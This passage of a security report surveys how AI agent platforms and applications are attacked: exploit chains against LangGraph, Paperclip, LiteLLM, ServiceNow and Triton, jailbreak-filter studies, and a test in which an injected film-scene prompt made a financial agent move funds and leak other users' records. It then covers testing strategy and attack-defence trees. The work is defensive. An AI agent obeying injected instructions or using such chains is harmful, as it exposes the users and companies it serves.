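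Check Point reported the flaws in November 2025. Three weeks later, LangChain fixed the SQL injection in SQLite, which broke the chain. It fixed the deserialisation flaw in March 2026. Until then, anyone who found another way to alter the stored checkpoints could still have exploited that flaw.

### Paperclip: an import that installs a program

Paperclip is an open-source platform for running groups of agents, which it organises into "companies". An agent's configuration can include a command that the Paperclip server runs when the agent starts. This is an intended feature, but it lets anyone who can configure and start such an agent run programs on the server. Layani's *Breaking the Paperclip*, a report for Oasis Security, describes how a stranger could do this in the mode that requires users to log in (CVE-2026-41679).

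The attacker needed only network access to the server. By default, Paperclip let anyone register and didn't verify their email address. A new user could then request a credential for Paperclip's command-line program and approve the request themselves. This gave them a lasting API key with "board" access, a level below the instance administrator, who controls the whole installation.

Only an instance administrator could create a new company directly, but Paperclip checked only for board access when a user imported a company from a file. The attacker could therefore import a company containing an agent with a malicious command. Paperclip made the importer a member of the new company, and members may wake its agents, so the attacker passed the last permission check and the server ran the command.

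According to the official record, MITRE's *CVE-2026-41679* (2026), the chain takes six API calls and works against the default configuration without any action by a legitimate user. Paperclip fixed the flaw by requiring administrator rights to import a new company. Registration remained open by default because the platform relies on it to bring in new users. That seems defensible as long as ordinary accounts have no other way to reach an agent's configuration, which a test has to establish.

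Layani found another way to break into Paperclip when it runs on a developer's computer. In this mode, Paperclip treated every request as coming from an administrator, on the assumption that only the developer's own programs could reach it. Those programs include the web browser, which runs code from other people's websites.

The attack uses DNS rebinding and starts when the developer opens the attacker's web page. The page's domain name has two addresses, the attacker's server and 127.0.0.1, which on every computer means the computer itself. The browser loads the page from the attacker's server, which then stops responding. For its next requests, the browser tries the second address and reaches Paperclip. It treats both addresses as the same website, so it lets the page's script read the replies. The script imports a company and wakes its agent, and the command runs with the developer's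 permissions. Paperclip now rejects requests with unfamiliar domain names and restricts which types of agent an import can install.

### LiteLLM: four versions, four chains

LiteLLM is a gateway, a program that a company's applications use to call models from many providers. It stores the providers' API keys, controls who may use which model and tracks the cost. STAR Labs' *Race Against The Patch* recounts how a team of security researchers prepared to attack LiteLLM at the Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 hacking contest. Between March and May, LiteLLM's developers repeatedly fixed flaws that the team's exploit chains depended on, and the team kept finding replacements.

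The first chain required no account. LiteLLM looked up every unknown key in its database, with no limit on attempts and ten database connections by default, so the attacker could send invented keys until the connections ran out. LiteLLM's login code treated the resulting error as a database failure, and an optional setting let requests through as the administrator during such failures. The attacker then requested an administrator's key during one of these failures. This took many attempts because the login check had to fail while the database could still save the new key.

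With that key, the attacker could use either of two features that execute code. One tested prompt templates and didn't restrict what a template could access on the server. The other let administrators write filters in Python and ran them in a sandbox that relied on an incomplete list of forbidden words. Through either feature, the attacker could control the server program with root privileges, the highest level. But the chain depended on the optional setting, and the contest organisers ruled it out. They instead let contestants start with the key of an ordinary internal user, who should only be able to send prompts to models.

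The second chain started from such a key. Users could create more keys for themselves, but only administrators should have been able to give a key access to management functions. LiteLLM checked the request field normally used to ask for this access, but not the same field placed inside the key's free-form metadata, where the code later looked to decide what the key could do. That code compared only the beginning of an address, so permission for "/user" included "/user/update", the function for editing user records. Users could edit their own records, including changing their role to administrator. LiteLLM had a check against this in the function that creates users, but not in the one that updates them.

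An administrator could connect LiteLLM to a tool by giving it a command that starts the tool's program. LiteLLM allowed only listed programs, but the list included Python, which can run any code. A comment in the source code described this as an accepted risk because only administrators could use the feature. That reasoning fails if an ordinary user can become an administrator.

LiteLLM's developers stopped users from changing their own role but left the first two flaws of that chain in place, so STAR Labs reused them. In the third chain, the attacker created a team, added the built-in administrator as a member and issued an invitation in the administrator's name. LiteLLM let team leaders invite anyone in their team, whatever that person's role. The sign-up function then gave the invited person's API key to anyone who had the invitation code, without requiring a login. The attacker only had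 to wait about a minute for the new team membership to take effect.

After the developers repaired the sign-up function, the team stopped trying to become an administrator and went after the master key, which controls the whole gateway. LiteLLM's settings can refer to a secret by name, and the program fills in the value when needed. In April, the developers had blocked such references in live requests, but not in settings stored with a key. An attacker with an ordinary account could therefore create a key whose settings named the master key as the password for an outside logging service. The attacker could also set that service's address to a public website that repeats back everything it receives. When the attacker used the new key, LiteLLM filled in the master key, sent it to the website and passed the reply back to the attacker, who could again use the tool-starting feature to complete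 the chain.

The software now rejects these references before saving them. The version used at the contest didn't include that fix, and STAR Labs later showed that an adapted chain still worked on it. The team didn't compete because the organisers hadn't accepted its registration.

From the second version on, the route to administrator rights changed, but the last step stayed much the same. So a tester who finds a feature that lets administrators run code has good reason to look for every route to administrator rights, including those that need several small flaws. STAR Labs used Claude Opus 4.6 for part of this search. The model found the database flaw in the first chain within minutes, but the team says people still had to work out how to combine the flaws.

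### What an agent's server holds

Agent servers are particularly valuable to attackers because of the credentials they hold. An agent that reads email, updates customer records and changes source code needs access to all three systems. If it works without supervision, its credentials have to be available whenever it runs. A gateway such as LiteLLM concentrates access even more, because many applications share the keys it stores.

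A prompt injection can usually do only what the agent's tools permit, but an attacker who runs code on the server can bypass them and read whatever the server program can read. Express Computer lists keys for model providers, past conversations, customer data and internal databases among the things at risk with LangGraph. Layani told SC Media that a compromise of Paperclip may give an attacker "access to far more than the application itself". He adds source code and other services on the company's internal network to the things at risk.

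Misuse of these credentials can also be hard to notice. Layani points out in his report that the receiving system may get only a valid token, which doesn't show who gave the agent its task or whether the agent is still doing it. Oasis sells products for this problem, but the LiteLLM case supports the concern, since the gateway needs the keys to work.

Attackers target such platforms. *Paperclip AI Flaws Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Commands* (Mascellino, 2026) mentions a flaw in Langflow, a similar tool, that attackers exploited within 20 hours. Express Computer reports that Check Point's researchers recommend treating agents like administrator accounts, with minimal permissions, short-lived credentials and network rules that limit which systems the server can reach. These measures reduce what an attacker gains from the attacks on LangGraph or Paperclip, but don't prevent them.

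### ServiceNow: giving orders as someone else

Sometimes the attacker wants the agent's abilities more than the server. Large organisations use the ServiceNow platform to handle internal requests, such as ordering a laptop or resetting a password. AppOmni, which sells security products for such platforms, found a flaw (CVE-2025-12420) that let an outsider who knew only an administrator's email address give orders to ServiceNow's AI agents in that person's name.

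ServiceNow added a way for outside agents to communicate with its own. The outside agents identified themselves with a secret, but ServiceNow had shipped the same secret to every customer. If someone presented that secret and a user's email address, the platform treated them as that user, without requiring a password or a second login factor.

AppOmni considered the risk from these two flaws alone relatively minimal. An attacker could pose as a colleague and ask support staff for a favour, but the replies went to an address the attacker didn't control. The AI agents made the impersonation far more serious because the same API accepted the identifier of an internal routine that starts agents. That routine would run any active agent the impersonated user had permission to use, even one the company had never made available in a chat. ServiceNow also supplied customers with an example agent that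 could create records in any table.

AppOmni's researcher posed as an administrator and told this agent to create a new user and give it the administrator role. The agent asked for confirmation before each change. The researcher couldn't see these requests, so he waited eight to ten seconds and then sent a message telling the agent to proceed. He then set a password for the new user through the normal password reset and logged in as an administrator.

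The human approval failed because it came through the same channel as the order. It could have caught an agent that misunderstood its user, but it couldn't detect that the user was an impostor. Better resistance to prompt injection would not have helped, because there was no injected text. The agent followed a clear instruction from a user the platform considered authorized.

ServiceNow changed the secret and removed the example agent within a week of AppOmni's report in October 2025. The Hacker News (2026) reports no evidence of exploitation. AppOmni warns that customers may have built equally powerful agents or similar connections. It recommends requiring a second login factor when someone links an outside account to a ServiceNow user, reviewing agents before they go live and switching off unused ones.

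### Triton: changing the answers from below

Attackers can also control a model through the software that runs it, such as NVIDIA's Triton Inference Server, which loads models, passes requests to them and returns their output. Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton* describes an exploit chain that starts with network access to the server and requires no account.

Triton's component for Python models consists of two programs that exchange data through shared memory. The shared memory has a long random name that outsiders shouldn't know, but when an attacker sent a certain very large request, Triton returned an error message that included the name.

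An internal name in an error message is normally a minor finding, but Triton's shared memory feature made this one exploitable. The feature lets clients avoid sending large amounts of data over the network. A client names a memory area, and Triton reads the model's input from it or writes the output to it. Triton didn't check whether the area belonged to the client, so an attacker with the leaked name could read and change the Python component's private memory through ordinary API calls.

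Wiz says that this access can lead to full control of the server, for example by corrupting data structures or forging messages between the two programs. It has not published the details of this third link, so outsiders can check the first two more easily. If the attack succeeds, the attacker can steal the models, read the data users send them and change the answers. The model itself would still pass any test of its behaviour, because the attacker changes the input before the model receives it or the output after the model produces it. NVIDIA released a fix in August 2025, less than three months after Wiz reported the chain.

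### Affected versions and repairs

The table lists the versions that contain the repairs. It leaves out the Bedrock case and Microsoft's red-team operation, which concern unnamed applications.

| Product | Exposed configuration | First repaired version |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic Kernel for Python | Search tool using the in-memory store with its default filter | 1.39.4 |
| Semantic Kernel for .NET | Sandbox plugin with file download | 1.71.0 |
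| LangGraph | Own servers, SQLite or Redis, filter chosen by users | SQLite package 3.0.1; Redis package 1.0.2; LangGraph 1.0.10 |
| Paperclip with login | Reachable over a network, default registration | 2026.416.0 |
| Paperclip on a developer's computer | Default | 0.3.1 |
| LiteLLM | 1.82.3 with the optional database setting; 1.83.7, 1.83.10 and 1.83.14 for anyone with an internal user's key | STAR Labs identifies the last repair by its code change, not by a release |
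| ServiceNow | Now Assist AI Agents and Virtual Agent API | 5.1.18 and 5.2.19 for the former; 3.15.2 and 4.0.4 for the latter |
| Triton | Python component | 25.07 |

The published version numbers don't always agree. AppOmni says the ServiceNow flaw begins with version 5.0.24 of Now Assist AI Agents, while MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026) starts at 5.0.26. For LangGraph's deserialisation flaw, Porat recommends version 1.0.10 of the main package, but his timeline lists the fix under version 4.0.1 of a separate checkpoint package. Updating both packages avoids having to choose between them. A scanner that compares version numbers with a single list could pass a vulnerable system. It also wouldn't detect whether the application lets users choose the filter.

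## What a test of the model alone can and cannot show

Many companies test an AI application by sending prompts to its model and judging the answers. These tests would have missed most of the links in the chains described so far. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) argues that AI red teaming concentrates on flaws in individual models and neglects the systems around them. It recommends testing both the model and the system, and using the results of each to guide the other. Its idea of red teaming is broader than a security assessment, running from the question of whether a problem needs AI at all to the system's retirement. The paper contains no measurements, so the case for testing the whole system has to rest on argument and other people's evidence.

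The argument has three premises:

1. The harm that a model's output can do depends on what the application lets that output do.
2. Some links in exploit chains do not involve the model.
3. Some defences exist only in the deployed system.

Testing only the model can overstate or understate the risk to an application. A jailbreak that works on the model may do no harm in production, because the application can't do anything harmful with the output or because another defence stops it. An attacker may also be able to take over an application whose model passes every test. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn of both errors in their paper on Microsoft's red team.

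They illustrate the first premise with a single model that could either assist with creative writing or summarise patient records. A failure in the second use could do far more damage. Likewise, the script in Quarkslab's chain would have done no harm on a page that neutralised it.

The LangGraph and Triton chains would be enough to support the second premise, but Bullwinkel and colleagues also describe two flaws that no prompt would have revealed. The first, from Microsoft's own testing, was in an AI application for processing video that used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common program for converting video files. An attacker could upload a specially made file to carry out server-side request forgery and might gain higher privileges. The developers updated FFmpeg and moved it to an environment without access to the internal network. The second flaw let researchers reconstruct encrypted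 answers from GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot, because the encryption hid the words but not the length of each token. Only a change in how the service transmits its data could fix that.

The third premise covers content security policies, ownership checks and network rules, none of which a model has by itself. It also covers some of the filters that screen prompts and answers. These filters belong to the model layer, but whoever deploys the model often chooses them, so a test of the model alone may not include them.

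### Jailbreaks that lead nowhere

Researchers usually report how often a jailbreak works on a model without safety filters. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested jailbreaks with the filters in place in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*. They collected 417 harmful requests, disguised them with ten published jailbreak methods and tried them on seven models. They ran six filters on the prompts, and five of those also checked the answers. When a filter checks both, an attack succeeds only if the filter misses the prompt, the model gives a harmful answer and the filter misses that answer too.

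One of the methods, TAP, uses a second model to keep rewriting the request until it works. It got harmful answers from a small open model, Mistral-7B, for 98% of the requests. The filter LlamaGuard missed both the prompt and the answer in 8% of cases. Some of those attempts failed anyway, so TAP could have beaten the model and filter together in at most 8% of cases. Testing only the model would have overestimated TAP's success rate against both at least twelvefold.

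The results depend heavily on the filter, though. Another filter, InjecGuard, let 55% of the same attacks through. A third, PromptGuard, caught nearly all of them but also flagged every one of the 417 harmless requests that the researchers had written for comparison, which made it unusable as tested. Xin and colleagues stress that nearly every method they tried can be detected by at least one of the six filters, but an application runs only one or two, which may not include the one that works best against a given attack.

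Most of the attacks were also not designed to get past filters, whereas a real attacker would adapt to them. ReNeLLM, which hides a request inside a harmless-looking scenario, did better than most, and OpenAI's moderation filter missed 39% of its attempts against GPT-4o. The models are old, and none of them could use tools. Above all, these filters mostly look for harmful content, and the email in EchoLeak contained none. The study is therefore good evidence that a jailbreak result for a chatbot can exaggerate the risk, but it is of little use for judging prompt injection in an agent.

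### Models that pass in applications that fail

Measuring the opposite error is harder because it requires testing the same system in two ways. *Beyond Jailbreaks* (2026), from the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports one such comparison. The company built a financial assistant for its own research. Users could ask it for their balance, their transactions or investment advice. The assistant had four tools for checking a user's identity, looking up balances, withdrawing funds and running SQL queries on the database.

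The first test used a standard library of attack prompts and gave a risk score of 11 out of 100, which counts as low. The attacks in the library's safety category all failed to get harmful content out of the model. But the agent always revealed its system prompt, disclosed its tools in 51.9% of attempts and followed injected instructions in about 20%.

The second test began with a program that questioned the agent and, through conversation alone, obtained the names of its four tools, the structure of the database, and the fact that it ran SQL queries exactly as it received them. The program also found that the content filter blocked only three keywords and that there was no limit on the number of requests. A second program then wrote attacks for this particular agent. One was framed as a film scene in which somebody had authorised an aggressive reshuffling of portfolios, and it instructed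 the agent to ignore errors about insufficient balances. On the fifth attempt, the agent reported moving $440,000 across 88 wallets, and the company says it confirmed from its logs that the agent had changed the balances. Another attack, framed as a forensic accounting investigation, obtained the financial records of three other users. The risk score for the second test was 71.

Palo Alto Networks sells the product that ran both tests and calculated both scores, and its article ends by advertising it. The article does not explain how the product calculates scores, and the company tested one agent, which it had built itself. Unlike the first test, the second used information about the tools and kept adapting its attempts. The article acknowledges both differences but does not separate their effects. A generic attack that kept adapting in the same way might have scored well above 11.

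The first test was also not strictly a model-only test, since it sent its prompts to the complete agent. But it resembled one because its prompt library was written for any model. The library contained nothing about wallets or withdrawals, so it couldn't reveal that the application would let one user's conversation change another user's balance. The individual attacks are more persuasive than the scores because they show that the tools did not verify that the user was entitled to the records and funds involved. The company recommends enforcing that check in the tools themselves. Both tests used only conversation, so neither would have found a flaw like those in LiteLLM or Triton.

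*Mind the Gap* (2025) attempted a more controlled comparison by testing OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b alone and inside an agent. It started with 50 harmful objectives and kept the 38 that the model refused when asked directly. It then produced 15 prompts that worked against the model and tried them on the agent. It also found attacks that worked on the agent, but these became less effective when the researchers repeated them. Because the study used one agent and carried over only 15 prompts from the model, it can show that the two kinds of test give different results, but not how much they would differ for other applications.

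### What testers report from practice

Microsoft's AI red team, formed in 2018, carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products from 2021 to October 2024, including both models and complete applications. Drawing on this work, Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that attacks on the complete system often work better than attacks on the model alone. They also found that simple methods often work as well as mathematical ones that optimise a prompt using the model's internal workings, which most commercial systems don't expose. In their experience, the most effective attacks often combine several tactics against several weaknesses.

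In *AI Red Teaming Still Comes Back to Identity, Access, and Attack Paths*, Van Tuyl (2026) recounts an interview in which he said his teams at SpecterOps, a security company that sells such assessments, mostly find old mistakes rather than new kinds of AI failure. Companies want value from AI quickly, so they connect it to everything and give it more access than they would normally allow. He regards prompt injection as the main new element and compares it to manipulating a person.

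Van Tuyl's example is the Salesloft Drift incident, in which attackers broke into one environment, found credentials there and stole the tokens that let a chatbot service access its customers' other systems. The attack did so much damage because of what the chatbot was connected to, and it did not start with a weakness specific to AI. He therefore advises starting with the identity a company has given its AI system, what that identity can read and do, and what happens if someone abuses it.

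Neither Microsoft nor SpecterOps has published a breakdown of its findings, so outsiders can't check what share involved the model. Microsoft's charts show which types of product the team tested and what percentage of operations looked for security flaws or for harmful content, but not where the flaws were. Four of its five case studies concern what a model writes, says or draws, and only the FFmpeg case concerns a conventional flaw, but the team chose the cases to illustrate its lessons, so they can't establish the share either.

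Van Tuyl leads more than 50 consultants, so his impression draws on a lot of work, but it also depends on who hires them. He says most organisations build applications around models rather than develop them, and testers of such applications will find many faulty permissions. A team working for a model developer would find different problems. His claim is believable for the ordinary company chatbot and fits the disclosed chains, but "most" is an expert's estimate rather than a measurement.

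### Counting attacks with several stages

*The Promptware Kill Chain* seems to offer the missing numbers. Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) examined 36 attacks on AI applications from February 2023 to January 2026 and recorded which of seven stages each one included:

- getting a prompt into the model's input;
- jailbreaking the model, or otherwise overcoming its restrictions;
- exploring what the application can reach;
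- making the instructions persist into later sessions;
- opening a channel for new orders from the attacker;
- spreading to other users or systems;
- doing the intended harm.

The paper gives three different totals for attacks with four or more stages. The total is "at least twenty-one" in the abstract, "at least fifteen" in the introduction, and 22 in a results table, which lists 13 attacks with four stages and nine with five. Counting the attacks in the paper's list of individual cases also gives 22. The introduction's figure matches the number for 2025 and 2026 alone, so it may be a partial count. No attack had more than five stages.

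Brodt and colleagues found four or more stages in 61% of their cases, but that figure can't be generalized to all attacks on AI applications. They call the cases "prominent" but do not explain how they selected them. Many are demonstrations by security researchers, who have more reason to publish an elaborate attack than a simple one. Selection also affects the apparent rise in attacks with four or more stages, from none of three in 2023 to seven of 12 in 2024 and 15 of 21 after that. The definition also excludes conventional software exploits that don't start with a prompt, so the Triton chain would not count however many steps it had.

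A stage is also different from a link in the chain, so the number of stages is a poor guide to how many layers an attack crossed. EchoLeak has four stages in the paper's list. One is persistence, because the attacker's email stays in the mailbox until Copilot retrieves it. The list leaves out the filter that missed some hyperlinks and the Teams service that carried the data out. An attack on DeepSeek's web application has only three stages, although it used a prompt to achieve cross-site scripting and take over an account, much as Quarkslab did.

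In 17 of the 36 listed cases, the attacker's instructions persisted somewhere such as a mailbox, a shared document or the assistant's long-term memory. A test that sends each prompt to a model in a fresh conversation has none of these, so it can't show whether an instruction will still be active next week. Brodt and colleagues also point out that an application that lets an attacker's prompt in is less dangerous if the attack can't persist, spread or trigger a serious action, which restates the first premise.

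### The case for testing the model alone

Model-only tests are still useful, and they have some advantages that full-stack assessments lack. The most obvious is that they take fewer resources. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, classed 47 papers as mainly about finding vulnerabilities and attacks and only 12 as mainly about defence. It suggests that this is partly because researchers can evaluate many attacks with only access to a model's API, whereas evaluating a defence requires an agent with tools and an environment to work in. A company can also run thousands of prompts overnight and repeat them the next day without risking customer data.

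Testing the model alone also makes it possible to compare models directly. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (2025) introduced a benchmark for the models that agents run on, built from ten "threat snapshots". Each snapshot isolates one moment when an agent calls its model, so researchers can test many models in the same situation without building the rest of the agent. This helps a company choose between two models for the same application. A full-stack assessment of two different products can't compare their models this way, because other parts of the products differ too.

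The benchmark uses attacks on a single step, on the grounds that a model that is weak there will also be weak in a task with many steps. This seems right, but a model that resists every attack on a single step may still fail over a long task, and a weak model may do little harm behind strict permission checks.

The developer of a model can often test only the model itself. It may have thousands of customers whose applications it has never seen and has no right to attack. It can build and test a few typical agents, but it can't know that one customer has given its agent a database account with too many permissions. However, when it repairs the model, everyone who builds on that model benefits, while a missing ownership check has to be added separately to each application that lacks it. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that Microsoft went through several rounds of attacking and improving its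 Phi-3 models during development.

Making the model more resistant to injection helps even if some attacks still succeed. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At a success rate of 20%, about what the prompt library achieved against the financial assistant, five attempts give the attacker a 67% chance. At 2%, five attempts give about a 10% chance, and the attacker needs 35 attempts for a 50% chance. Real attackers learn from their failures, so they would probably need fewer. The improvement does little to stop an attacker who can send prompts all day, as Quarkslab's team could, but it greatly reduces the chances of one who can send only a few strange emails before an employee reports them.

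A model's answer can be harmful by itself. If a chatbot encourages a distressed user to hurt themselves, no further step is needed, so testing what the model says is close to testing what can go wrong. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe such conversations as part of their work. Even in these cases, the finished product's system prompt and filters can change the result.

### Whether sound design makes such tests secondary

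A security engineer might accept all of these advantages and still consider model-only tests secondary. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise assuming that a model given untrusted input will produce arbitrary output and reveal any private information in that input. An application designed on this assumption should be safe whether its model resists 90% of injections or 99%. If it isn't, the designers should fix the application rather than look for a better model.

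For actions that ordinary code can check, this is correct. Code can determine whether a user owns a wallet, and a film scene in the prompt won't change the result. Testers can examine such a check by replacing the model with a hostile stand-in (see "Running the assessment"), which makes the model's resistance irrelevant.

But code can't check everything people use a model for. Suppose the workplace assistant is allowed to reply to suppliers, and an injected instruction makes it accept a higher price. Checks on the recipient, the tool and the message for secrets would all pass. Or suppose the assistant summarises a contract and leaves out the clause that the other side wants the reader to miss, which requires no tool. A company can have a person review such output, but a reviewer who has to reread the whole contract gains little from the summary. For these tasks, the model's resistance to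 injected instructions is a large part of the defence, so somebody has to measure it.

Brodt and colleagues compared 21 types of defence and concluded that all those that prevent an attack, rather than making it less likely or limiting the damage, significantly reduce usability. One such defence uses separate models for the user's instructions and untrusted material, which makes a continuous conversation harder. Another confines every action to a sandbox. These ratings are the researchers' judgements, not experimental results, but they fit the case of Copilot, which would be less useful if it ignored email from outsiders. Most companies will probably accept a compromise that still relies partly on the model's ability to resist attacks.

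The engineer's reply is therefore strongest for serious actions with clear rules, such as payments, deletions and access to other people's records. Even there, someone has to test whether the design works. Semantic Kernel had a validator and Copilot marked its answers as code, but both defences failed for reasons that could not be seen in the model's output. Good design makes it less important to test the model alone and more important to test the application.

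Testers can still use earlier model tests to save time when they assess an application. Bullwinkel and colleagues give the example of instructions written in base64, which encodes data as ordinary characters. Larger models can often read base64 and smaller ones may not, so there is little point in trying encoded attacks on an application whose model can't read them. Testers can also save their prompts and rerun them with little effort when the provider replaces the model. If the new model follows instructions that the old one refused, they have a reason to repeat their attacks on the application.

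## Choosing the attack paths and the scope

A full-stack assessment is a security test of the model, the application, the APIs and the hosting together, including the routes between them. Even a small application has more of these routes than a team can try in a few weeks, so the planners have to choose which attack paths to test. An attack path is a route from an attacker's starting position to a stated harm, whether or not anyone has shown that it works. The planners also have to decide which systems the testers may touch. If they decide this before identifying the attack paths, they may rule out the most important ones.

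### From the harm back to the starting point

Planning begins with the harms. OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) recommends giving priority to applications that handle sensitive data or guide high-stakes actions. It also wants the objectives fixed in advance, such as stealing critical data or making an important business process misbehave. For the workplace assistant described earlier, which searches documents, reads mail and writes to the calendar, a company might list four harms:

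- an outsider reads internal documents;
- an outsider sends or changes something in an employee's name;
- an employee reads a colleague's conversations;
- someone without authority takes over the server or the cloud account.

Each entry names a person and a result, so the testers can say afterwards whether that result occurred. "Prompt injection" would be a poor entry because an injection may have no further effect.

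The planners then list the components. In *How We Test AI*, Damiris (2026) says that testers at the security company Anvil Secure record the model's provider, family and version, then the databases, memory stores, tools, outside services and points where a person oversees the agent. HackerOne's *H1 LLM Application Pentest*, which describes a commercial test, adds other questions, including how the application's behaviour differs between user roles and what rate limits apply at the application, the gateway and the model provider. Quarkslab's customer, for example, had no limit on prompts.

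The list should also include identities, which are the accounts, keys and tokens that components use, and what each one permits. The workplace assistant has the employee's session, the accounts that the document search and the server program run under, and the keys for the calendar and the rented model. Software diagrams often leave out identities, although these determine how far an attacker can get. In gfuzzer's test of the Bedrock application, the damage depended on how many files one cloud account could read.

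The planners use both lists to draw a data-flow diagram, with a box for each component and an arrow for each data transfer. They mark the trust boundaries that the arrows cross. Damiris looks for these boundaries where users type, where outside content comes in, where agents exchange messages and where the application connects to tools and internal systems. The diagram should also include transfers that happen after the application answers the user. In Quarkslab's chain, the harm came when an administrator opened a stored conversation.

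The planners can work backward from each harm, asking at each step what the attacker would need just before it, until they reach something the attacker already has. For example, an outsider can read internal documents only if the text leaves the company. It could leave in an email that the assistant sends, in a request by a tool that fetches web pages, or in the address of an image that the employee's browser loads. The image route requires a content security policy that permits the image's site, a page that displays the image, and an answer that contains its address. The model writes that answer only if it follows an instruction in its prompt, and the instruction can arrive in an email. Anyone can send the company an email, so this path is complete.

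Another path to the same harm doesn't use the assistant's tools. It starts from an ordinary account and goes through the missing ownership check to the cloud key in the earlier example.

Planning forwards from everything an attacker can do produces many attack paths that lead to no harm. A team that thinks of the application mainly as a chatbot will also start every path with a prompt, and the attacks on LangGraph and Triton did not start with one. Starting from the harm makes such attacks easier to think of, because a planner who asks who could change the model's answers will eventually consider the server that passes them on. Testers will still do some work forwards when they notice something odd.

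### Attack-defence trees

Attack paths to the same harm usually share some links, so an attack-defence tree can show them together with less repetition than a list. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) builds such trees for a representative healthcare assistant, which answers questions from patients and clinicians, looks up health records and calls outside services such as translators and medical knowledge bases. The paper analyses a design and does not test attacks on a running system. The root of each tree is one of three harms: interfering with medical procedures, leaking health records or blocking access to them.

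Below the root are the steps that lead to the harm, joined by three kinds of connector:

- **OR** means that any one of the steps is enough. An attacker can control what reaches the model by stealing a clinician's login or by intercepting the connection.
- **AND** means that the attacker needs all of the steps, in any order. An attack on the training data may require both that the developers trained the model on health records and that the attacker can reach the model.
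- **Ordered AND**, which the paper calls SAND, means that one step must come before another. The attacker has to gain control of the prompt before injecting anything into it.

Each defence sits in the tree under the attack step it makes harder. Two-factor login, for instance, sits under the theft of a clinician's login. That step stays in the tree because a determined attacker may still get past two-factor login.

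Nagaraja and Bahsi divide every path into preconditions, which give the attacker a foothold, and execution, which uses it. Their main example is a prompt injection that changes medical advice. It has five alternative preconditions: stealing a user's login, taking over a user's computer, being a malicious user, stealing an API key, or intercepting the web session. The execution step is the injection, either direct or through a source such as a tampered translator or knowledge base. An ordered AND connects the two parts, meaning that one of the preconditions must be met before the injection.

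### Putting numbers on the steps

To compare paths, Nagaraja and Bahsi used the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a public standard that rates the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10. Its base score combines a rating of the impact with a rating of how easy the flaw is to exploit. Version 3.1 calculates the second rating as follows:

Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

Attack vector (AV) is how close the attacker must be, from anywhere on the network to physical contact. Attack complexity (AC) is low if the attack works without special conditions and high if it needs them, such as precise timing. Privileges required (PR) is the level of account access the attacker must already have, and user interaction (UI) is whether someone else must act, such as by clicking a link. An analyst picks a category for each metric, and the standard assigns a number to each category.

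A remote, easy attack that needs no account and no user action gets the highest value for all four factors, so its exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 3.9. If a user has to act, the last factor falls from 0.85 to 0.62 and exploitability falls to about 2.8. If instead the attack is complex, the complexity factor falls from 0.77 to 0.44 and exploitability falls to about 2.2.

SearchLeak scored 2.8 points lower than EchoLeak. The click it requires accounts for only about one point of that, so most of the difference must come from other ratings, although The Next Web attributed the lower score to the click.

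For each step in their trees, Nagaraja and Bahsi looked for a similar known vulnerability and used its ratings. Where nothing matched, they adapted the ratings of the nearest equivalent. To combine steps joined by an OR, they took the highest score, because the attacker will choose the easiest alternative. For an AND, ordered or not, they took the lowest, because the hardest requirement limits the attacker. The five preconditions of the prompt injection, in the order given above, scored 2.84, 3.89, 2.84, 2.07 and 2.22, so the precondition stage scored 3.89.

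The execution step counts as low in complexity if most of the preconditions do, and as high otherwise. In the undefended assistant, four of the five preconditions are low in complexity, so the injection also scored 3.89, as did the whole path. Impact is added only once, at the root, and here it is 3.6, which gives a base score of 7.5 after rounding up.

The authors then changed the ratings to represent defences and recalculated. One kind of defence makes a precondition harder to meet, for example by requiring stronger proof of identity. Guardrails clean up the text that reaches the model and keep instructions in separate fields. The cost level runs from 1 for a minor configuration change to 4 for an organisation-wide programme.

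| Defences against the prompt injection | Preconditions | Injection | Whole path | Base score | Cost level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.89 | 3.89 | 3.89 | 7.5 | – |
| Harden one precondition, the takeover of a user's computer | 2.84 | 3.89 | 2.84 | 6.5 | 3 |
| Harden all five preconditions | 1.62 | 2.22 | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–3 |
| Guardrails only | 3.89 | 2.22 | 2.22 | 5.9 | 1–3 |
| Harden all five and require human approval of serious actions | 1.62 | 1.62 | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–4 |

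Hardening one precondition achieves little because the attacker can use another. Guardrails alone do better, and hardening all five preconditions does better still. Adding human approval after that doesn't change the result, because the preconditions are already the limiting stage. Nagaraja and Bahsi see this as a way to avoid duplicating defences that achieve the same reduction, but they still consider human approval useful as a last resort. This ranking doesn't hold for every attack. In a second example, an attack on the software that coordinates the assistant's tasks, defences at the execution stage brought the path down to 1.62 without hardening the preconditions. Those defences included a list of permitted tasks and checks on their sequence.

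### How far to trust the scores

All these scores are analysts' estimates. Nobody measured how often the attacks succeed, so a fall from 3.89 to 1.62 does not mean that they succeed less than half as often. Analysts also assumed the effect of each defence. Any guardrail that moves the injection from low to high complexity lowers its score from 3.89 to 2.22, whether it stops a fifth of injections or nearly all of them. Only testing can show how many a guardrail stops.

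The rules for combining steps also have odd consequences. A sequence gets the score of its hardest step, so a path with ten equally hard steps scores the same as a path with one. The majority rule can even make an application look safer when the attacker gains options. Suppose the analysts found three further preconditions for the prompt injection, all complex. Four preconditions would then be easy and four complex, and the paper treats a tie as high complexity. The score of the undefended path would fall from 3.89 to 2.22, even though the attacker could still use every easy option.

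Human approval is given no value in the table, but this holds only if the other defences work as rated. If one of the five fails, the injection stage becomes the attacker's main obstacle again. Security tests often find such failures, as with the validator in Semantic Kernel, so a company has reason to pay for a second defence even if the formula gives it no value.

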